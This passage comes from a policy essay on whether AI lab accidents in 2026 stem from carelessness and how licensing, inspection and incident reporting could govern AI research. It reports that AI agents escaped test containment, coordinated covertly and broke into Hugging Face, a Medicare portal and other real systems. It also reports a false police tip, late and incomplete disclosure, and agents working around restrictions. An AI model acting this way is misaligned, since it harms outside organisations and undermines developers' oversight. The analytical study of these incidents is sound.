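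Whether careless actors also cause more harm depends on when the count starts. Since 1975, known attacks have killed at least 87 people, nearly all of them in Rhodesia. The Sverdlovsk accident killed at least 66. In 1995 an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a virus that mosquitoes carry, killed about 300 people in Venezuela and Colombia, and many investigators think it escaped from a laboratory that was using an identical strain. Counting that epidemic as an accident gives accidents the higher toll, even without the 1977 flu. But if the count starts in 1939, Japan's attacks killed more people than all the confirmed accidents together. There have been so few large events that one more of either kind could reverse the answer, so the record can't show that accidents will be the greater danger in future. Snyder-Beattie's argument suggests that attacks are the more likely cause of the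 very worst catastrophes, but it doesn't easily apply to AGI, because AI companies deliberately build the most capable models they can.

The claim that careless actors are easier to regulate has some support. In an early study of typhoid infections in laboratories, 16 of the 23 with a known cause came from mouth pipetting, or sucking liquid into a glass tube, which laboratories have largely given up. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 American laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, far more than Blacksell and colleagues found worldwide for the years since 2000. They think infections have probably become rarer, though a survey and a search of published reports are not really comparable.

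Other accidents suggest that rules have limits. A scientist at the University of Chicago died of plague in 2009. The university blamed lax use of coats and gloves, but colleagues disputed this. Two years later, someone in the same laboratory caught anthrax. At Texas A&M University, a researcher caught brucellosis while cleaning a supposedly foolproof chamber for spraying microbes. In Australia, a researcher caught dengue fever from a mosquito in the laboratory despite wearing the right equipment and apparently making no mistake.

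Better monitoring can catch some accidents that training misses. In 2022 Dutch officials found polio virus in wastewater and traced it to a laboratory worker who had no symptoms and so could not have known to report the infection. Laboratories also have less reason to hide leaks if they expect outsiders to detect them. Secret weapons programmes and gray zone laboratories are much harder to monitor, because officials first have to know they exist.

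## Whether carelessness explains the accidents at AI companies

AI agents caused a series of accidents in 2026, and the companies responsible published enough about them for outsiders to look for carelessness. A company is careless if it skips a precaution it already has or could easily take. If nobody knows how to prevent an accident, the problem is technical. An accident can involve both, since it may be careless to run an experiment that nobody knows how to control.

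### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden answer, working alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online anyway, left each other messages, divided the work and searched other companies' systems for solutions. An unreleased research model did most of this. The search led the agents to break into Hugging Face, the machine learning platform.

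The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer, but they had read online that the test would also check how they found it, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and copied part of it into a public dataset. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) says they reached material including internal credentials and five customer datasets, which all appear to relate to AI tests. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to the software it distributed. The agents also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

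Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face knew AI agents were responsible but not whose model was running them. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cited sources who said that by the time OpenAI noticed, the threat was long contained and the FBI already knew.

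OpenAI's account contains good evidence of carelessness. The company already had monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm, but it didn't run them on these tests. In late May one of its teams had seen an agent leaving messages and getting online when it shouldn't have. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise what was happening, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards from its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It later found that ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

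OpenAI adds that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring, knowing what had happened.

However, better precautions would not have solved the whole problem. Developers don't yet know how to train a model to reliably give up on an impossible task. Before the accident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI had tested the barrier beforehand, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in another company's software.

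Even a hundredfold improvement may be too little for a company that runs tests on this scale. Suppose an AI attacks something it shouldn't in one run out of a thousand. The improvement would cut that to one in 100,000, but a million runs would still produce about ten attacks.

Outsiders have tended to blame the people. The security company Recorded Future titled its piece on the accident *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American that the agent hadn't really run amok, and the magazine described it as pursuing its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. That is a fair objection to headlines about a "rogue" AI, but a break-in does as much damage when the agent is trying to pass a test as when it has rebelled.

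The accident therefore had both careless and technical causes, and OpenAI fixed some of the careless ones within weeks. It now requires monitors on all training and tests in which its strongest models use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A regulator could have required either measure before July.

### The Medicare portal

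OpenAI took much longer to find an earlier accident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal agent without the public models' usual safeguards was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in.

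The harm seems to have been small. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said that the agent was not believed to have reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may have been affected.

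OpenAI's email to the agency described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified. This description was accurate but incomplete, because OpenAI had broken into the agency's server.

The break-in again looks like a mixture of carelessness and an unsolved technical problem. OpenAI gave an agent with reduced safeguards access to the live internet, and the agent didn't stop when one agency's system blocked it. OpenAI's delay in reporting the break-in is harder to excuse. The company may have needed some time to check its facts, but no technical problem prevented it from sending an email within a month. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI had taken too long. Albanese dated the break-in to 18 July, a month later than the tabled documents do. The Australian side was also slow.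 The email went to an address for public tips, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

### Anthropic's tests on the real internet

Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during four tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the same outside partner had built all four tests. In each test the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online. In one case the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, according to TechSpot. In another it published a malicious software package, which 15 systems downloaded in about an hour.

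The configuration mistake was plain carelessness, by Anthropic or its partner. But Anthropic also faulted the models for tending to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task, which it calls "recklessness". One model, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after it recognised that the target was probably real. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target had nothing to do with the exercise. The human mistake was the same in both cases, and the damage depended partly on how the model reacted.

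Recklessness in the models themselves complicates the argument for regulation, which assumes that the careless actors are people. A fine won't deter a reckless model. A regulator can still make a company show that it has looked for recklessness and trained against it, but the company may not know how to remove it completely.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed some milder cases, a few of them on websites run by US government agencies. Claude had submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and run commands on a server with a basic flaw. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

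The false tip to the Philadelphia police was one of these cases. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page was about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) describes another case, in which agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications after their practice websites failed to load.

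Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. It also thinks that clearer instructions might have prevented some of them, but that people give models vague tasks every day, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026).

The Philadelphia test was carelessly designed. A model that invents tasks for random pages on the real internet will sooner or later reach a form it shouldn't submit, and the engineers could have stopped it from submitting any. But Anthropic is right that persistence is a wider problem. In August, Australia's signals intelligence agency discussed an AI assistant whose user had only wanted a place in a gym class (ASD 2026). The assistant booked classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting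 list and couldn't undo it.

### What the published accidents leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's most sophisticated AI developers, and both made mistakes that they could have avoided without any technical breakthrough. These mistakes make it hard to contrast careless developers with sophisticated ones. Technical skill even helped make the worst accident possible, because a much weaker model would probably never have got out of the test. Competition may have encouraged some of the haste, as the race model predicts, but the companies' accounts give little direct evidence of that.

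These two companies appear in this evidence because they searched for accidents and published what they found, so this evidence doesn't show that they are the most careless. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found three break-ins. It discovered the fourth, from January, only in August, while collecting material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in through a similar review. A developer that never searched would seem to have had no accidents, just as a country that doesn't make laboratories report infections seems to have very few.

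Most of the details also come from the companies, which have reasons to present their mistakes favorably. There are some outside checks. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the Hugging Face accident, and Anthropic has given METR wide access to its transcripts and staff.

The recorded harm has been small, and nobody is known to have been hurt. This is only modestly reassuring, because these agents were looking for test answers and spending figures and had little reason to do anything worse. A more capable system with a different task might have more reason to.

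### Rasmussen's virus leaks

Rasmussen published her satire on 20 October, after most of these disclosures. Lab 1 is recognisably OpenAI and Lab 2 is Anthropic. Between leaks, she describes how she would expect an ordinary person to react. This person at first assumes that somebody will investigate, and by the end doubts that these laboratories should regulate themselves. Labs 3 and 4 then announce leaks of their own, and Labs 1 and 2 reply that they have had thousands. The joke works because people would be horrified to hear a virologist talk like this.

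The comparison exaggerates one thing, since OpenAI could stop its agents by ending the tests and then quarantine the model's weights.

Rasmussen argues that virology is regulated while AI companies regulate themselves. Her claim about virology is mostly true of American universities that study select agents. But she goes too far when she writes that virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks, because a privately funded company can still legally engineer a dangerous virus that isn't on any list. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* also notes that gain-of-function research remains legal and that outsiders see little of what private laboratories do.

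The second half is no longer strictly true, given the reporting rules in the European Union and California. But California's rules wouldn't cover most of the accidents described here. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A false tip in a spam folder doesn't qualify, and the Medicare break-in probably doesn't either. Whether the Hugging Face accident qualifies is more debatable.

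Existing laws might cover break-ins by AI, and the law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australia's criminal and privacy laws may apply. But hacking offences usually depend on intent, and apparently nobody at OpenAI intended to break into Medicare. Australia plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027. In the United States, a White House task force responded to the visa forms by telling AI companies that disclosing such behaviour was "not optional", according to Cross, but such a demand is much weaker than a licence condition.

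Rasmussen is broadly right about the contrast. American inspectors can make unannounced visits to a university that keeps plague bacteria, but in June 2026 none could have entered OpenAI and ordered it to turn on its monitors.

### Deliberate misuse

People can also use AI to cause harm on purpose. OpenAI warns that abilities like those of its agents will become more widely available, and that attackers may then use them to work faster and on a larger scale than human hackers can.

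Recorded accidents with pathogens outnumber recorded attacks, but the same may not be true of AI, because many criminals could sell stolen data and few could profit from an epidemic.

If attacks turn out to cause more harm than accidents, that would be evidence against the claim that careless actors are the greater danger from today's AI. It would be weaker evidence about AGI, because such attackers use AI as a tool, and the argument is about systems that escape their developers' control. Victims' carelessness also matters. The OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face partly by using users' login details they found exposed on the internet, which a criminal could also have found.

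It isn't always clear who is malicious. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic found five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. The users may have wanted a weapon, or they may have been scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

### Do some developers take more care than others?

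If carelessness causes accidents, careful developers should have fewer of them. The published numbers can't show whether they do, because they depend on how hard each company looked for accidents. Comparing the companies' precautions is more useful.

Since its accidents, Anthropic has built a program that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the program blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's system alerts staff, who then have up to half an hour to decide whether the alarm is false. As described, Anthropic's approach is safer when events move quickly, though OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdowns. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves and date from after the accidents. Much less is public about how carefully other developers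 run their internal tests.

The clearest difference in care is between a company's products and its experiments. OpenAI ran its hacking tests without many of the protections its customers get, and Anthropic ran its tests without the cyber safeguards of its released models. Both had a reason, since safeguards can hide what a model can do. But the models then had the least protection while attempting the most dangerous tasks. A law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered these tests.

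Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because a government body had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no product to launch, reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during its own testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Any regulator that tests dangerous models will need good containment of its own.

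## Licensing and inspecting AI research

Regulators can easily find the companies whose AI agents broke into other people's systems in 2026, so rules should be easier to enforce against them than against a terrorist or a secret weapons programme. Whether the rules would make the companies more careful depends on why they were careless.

### Whether careless companies respond to rules

Rules are good at catching the kind of carelessness where nobody got round to taking a precaution. OpenAI, for example, had monitors but didn't run them on its hacking tests. An inspector with a checklist could probably have found that in an afternoon, and the company would have had little reason to resist, since it extended its monitoring anyway after seeing the consequences.

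Companies also pay attention when a government can take away their income. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invited developers to give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release, as JURIST reported in *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The scheme was voluntary, and the order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public temporarily lost access to them. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, thinks this had the intended effect on other developers. When OpenAI previewed its next model two weeks later,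 it made a point of mentioning its engagement with the government.

That changes how a company talks to officials, but not necessarily how it runs its experiments. There is hardly any direct evidence yet that AI rules prevent accidents. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts about the most promising measures because the measures' effectiveness "remains uncertain".

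Rules have more trouble with a developer who misjudges the danger. Suppose an accident would cost outsiders $10 billion, the law would make the developer pay all of it, and a precaution that prevents the accident costs $5 million. If the chance of the accident is 1%, the developer's expected bill is $100 million and the precaution is a bargain. But a developer who believes the chance is one in 10,000 expects a bill of only $1 million, so it skips the precaution. Liability works through the developer's own estimate of the risk, and here the estimate is the problem. (It also fails if the damage is larger than everything the company owns.)

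A rule that requires the precaution doesn't depend on the developer's estimate of the risk. Compulsory insurance might also help, because the insurer would set the premium using its own estimate. But the developer's judgement still matters wherever a rule lets the developer decide whether the rule applies.

Commercial pressure makes this worse, even at a company that wants regulation. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic said the draft contained "sensible policies". The journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*,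 replied that it was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law. Anthropic's chief executive had called for regulation only a month earlier and may well have meant it, but the draft is a good reason not to let companies choose the thresholds.

### What would replace the list of agents

Nobody can list dangerous AI models in advance the way officials list select agents, so lawmakers need another way to decide which projects the rules cover. The main options are the amount of computing used in training, the abilities a model shows in tests, and how well it predicts text.

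Computing is the easiest to measure. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. California's law covers models above 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union presumes that a model above 10²⁵ could pose a systemic risk, so both rules would apply to this model.

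The developer can do this calculation before training starts, which is a great advantage for a rule about research. But a fixed threshold becomes less reliable as methods improve. If a better method achieves the same result with half the computing, the new model needs 6 × 10²⁵ operations and falls outside California's law, although it is just as dangerous. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends basing regulation on uses and effects, with only sparing use of such technical proxies.

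Tests of ability measure the danger more directly. Trump's June order set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and the results determine which models count as "covered". Tests also catch small models that are surprisingly capable. But developers have to build a model before anyone can test it, so the result comes after at least part of the risky work.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a third measure in November 2026. During the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. The loss is its average error on text it hasn't seen:

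loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of a quarter has a perplexity of 4, which means it is about as uncertain as someone guessing between four equally likely options. If that probability rises to a half, the perplexity falls to 2.

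Pachocki suggested that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, then called on 30 November for standards that would keep people "in control of the future" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman wanted companies to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

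One clear advantage of perplexity over computing is that it reflects improvements in training methods. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Much of the recent progress came from using computing more efficiently, so a limit on computing alone would miss it.

But pretraining is only the first stage. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code, and none of the resulting improvement appears in the pretraining loss. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A perplexity limit would have missed most of that progress. Perplexity would be a more informative measure now, because pretraining has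 started improving quickly again.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists them: loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change their loss by altering the training or the format of the evaluation, and a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The summary also reproduces some of his figures, including these. Lower loss is better, and a higher index score means a more capable model.

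| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule requiring extra safeguards for models with a loss below 0.88 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, the more capable model. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so losses can't be compared directly between companies, although trends can.

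Kaplan would rather combine measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is sensible, but it gives companies and regulators more to argue about than a single number does.

No single trigger is enough, but the triggers become available at different times. The developer knows the amount of computing before training, can follow the loss during training, and can test abilities once the model works well enough. A regulator could therefore use the amount of computing to decide who must notify it, review a project sooner if the loss drops unexpectedly, and use test results to decide what the model may have access to. A crude numerical threshold does less harm if crossing it triggers a review than if crossing it makes the research illegal.

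### A licence before training

IAPS sees the select agent programme as a precedent for licensing AI during development, before there is a product to sell. The plans that a laboratory writes for plague could be adapted fairly well to AI. A developer's security plan would explain how it protects the model's weights from theft. Its containment plan would cover what the model can reach during training and testing, and who monitors it. Its incident plan would name the person who can shut the model down and the people to call outside the company. OpenAI's misdirected email about the Medicare break-in suggests that a list of outside contacts would have been useful.

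The programme also requires separate permission for certain experiments with an agent a laboratory already holds. In AI, the obvious candidates would be connecting an untested model to the internet, running hacking tests with its safeguards off, and letting it do much of the work of building its successor. Amodei suggested something similar for the last case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He also wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training, though he opposes a general pause.

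A licence deals with misjudgement better than liability does, because somebody without the developer's incentives reads the risk assessment before the work starts. If licences are required for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ also can't easily convince itself that it is exempt, even if it believes its project isn't dangerous.

The main drawback of licensing is delay. One researcher expected to wait a year for registration with the select agent programme, and in a year an AI company may release several generations of models. If an AI licence took that long, companies would have a strong reason to move the work abroad or split it into pieces that fall below the threshold. A short deadline for the regulator would avoid this, provided the regulator could meet it.

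### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Biosafety levels are the part of pathogen regulation that an AI company has copied most directly. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy with AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the four biosafety levels for laboratories. Level 1 was for systems with no real potential for catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Level 2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet much use to anyone, for example because a search engine would provide the same information. Level 3 was for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that can act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left level 4 and above to be defined later.

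Each level from 2 upwards requires security safeguards, which protect the weights from theft, and deployment safeguards, which limit what people can do with the model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon. The company added filters that block dangerous questions about such weapons and limited how quickly data can leave the servers that hold the weights.

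Anthropic now assesses models against thresholds for particular dangers. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treats the model as having passed a threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not passed a higher threshold, for help with novel kinds. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

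A virologist chooses a biosafety level before an experiment, based on the microbe and the procedure. Before Anthropic can assign an AI level, it has to test the model to find out what it can do, and the testing is itself risky. Safeguards for finished products did nothing to prevent the break-ins during Anthropic's own tests. If the AI levels had followed the biosafety manual more closely, they would have set a level for the test as well.

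A company can also rewrite its own policy. The 2023 version committed Anthropic to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't provide the safeguards for the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that general promise, arguing that stopping alone would not help if competitors carried on. It kept a narrower promise to delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, and it promised more public reporting. The argument has some merit, and the race model leads to much the same conclusion about competition. But a safety promise that gives way when competitors carry on becomes weaker as competition increases.

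A law can make such a policy partly enforceable without dictating its contents. California's law, for example, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Anthropic could still weaken its framework, but it would have to publish the change and explain why.

### Inspectors

The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, according to its *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic*. AI would need far fewer, since only about five companies train frontier models. The difficulty is the government's lack of AI expertise, which IAPS describes. An agency has to compete for staff with the companies it inspects, which can pay much more.

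Inspectors need little expertise to check a log and see whether the monitors are on. It is much harder to judge whether a new model might escape in a way nobody has thought of. Biology's inspectors mostly check known precautions against known microbes, so their record is encouraging only about the simpler kind of inspection. The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that policymakers should still act on risks they can't quantify. That seems right, but an official who can't quantify a risk will find it hard to overrule a company that says it can.

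A shortage of inspectors can also make a compulsory check optional in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that requires an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Under the framework, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by its deadline. Suppose five companies each release four models a year and an evaluation takes a team six weeks. One team could finish eight evaluations in a year, and the other 12 models would be released without one. Three teams could evaluate all 20.

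The United States has so far relied on voluntary agreements. CAISI tests models before release under deals with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In September 2026 the heads of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes independent audits and protections against unintended access to other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has since become a little firmer. Hashim and colleagues report that its super intelligence task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

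An invited inspector may see evidence that it can't publish. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. This may be true, and publishing them could make the race worse. A government inspector could read the same material without making it public. But the inspector might still struggle to interpret it, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure about it.

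Anthropic plans to go further and host evaluators from several outside organisations. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, and says they will report incidents and check safety practices. This would be better than occasional visits, because it is hard to hide problems from a resident evaluator. The weakness is again that the company can end the arrangement.

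### Incident reports

California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while NIH expects an immediate report after a clear exposure in a laboratory. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, set a limit of 72 hours, and three of its four definitions of an incident didn't require anyone to have been harmed, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

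The Medicare break-in illustrates the difference. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September. A 72-hour limit would have required a report to the regulator by 15 August, and a 15-day limit by 27 August, two weeks before the email. These deadlines would apply only if the break-in counted as an incident, which it probably doesn't under California's definition.

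The European Union has a similar problem. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It is therefore unclear how far the duty covers an agent that breaks into a system and does little damage. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI didn't report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and hasn't disclosed whether it reported the Australian break-in. LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It recommends a broader reading of the duty and better incentives to report voluntarily.

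This is the clearest case of a rule depending on a careless company's own judgement. If the company thinks an incident was minor, it sends no report, and nobody else learns enough to disagree. The best remedy is probably to define incidents by what the model did, such as getting into a system without permission, and let the regulator judge how serious they were. The reporting deadline would still run only from when the company discovers an incident, so a law would also have to require the company to look for them.

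### Orders to stop

A developer can pause a training run more easily than a laboratory with a suspended registration can stop an experiment on animals. The developer can save the partly trained model and resume later, although 100,000 idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day at an assumed $2 per chip per hour.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. Another bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). This ability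 matters because an order to stop is useless if the company has lost track of where its agents are running.

"Imminent catastrophic risk" is a hard standard to meet. None of the 2026 accidents would clearly have met it, and by the time an official could prove that a model posed such a risk, the model might be difficult to stop. The select agent programme can suspend a laboratory for breaking the rules, without showing that a catastrophe is close. An AI regulator would need a similar power to deal with carelessness, perhaps to stop a company's tests if it had turned off its monitors.

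### Which laws apply and who could stop a project

California's law covers some research as well as release, because large developers must regularly summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so any company in that group takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

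The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on new models in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. The Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But once a company offers the model on the market, its duty to assess and reduce serious risks also covers the model's development.

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills in Congress that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to check the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent because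 there are so few frontier developers.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would have the government do the testing itself. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments".

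| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Research or release | Who could stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | In force | Both, mostly through disclosure | Nobody in advance; the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | Both, mostly through disclosure | Nobody in advance; the attorney general can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | In force | Mainly release | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |
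| US export controls | In force, and used in June | Access to models | The Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Both | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Mainly release | The new regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Both | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Amodei's plan | A company leader's proposal | Both | The government, if it judged the training too risky |

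None of the laws in force requires a company to get permission before it starts training an AI model, even the most powerful one in the world. A university, by contrast, needs approval before it works with plague bacteria.

### One training run under the SAFE AI Act

Suppose Congress has passed the SAFE AI Act and it is fully in effect. Larkfield, a fictional company that is well meaning and in a hurry, plans to train a model called L5 with five times as much computing power as its last one.

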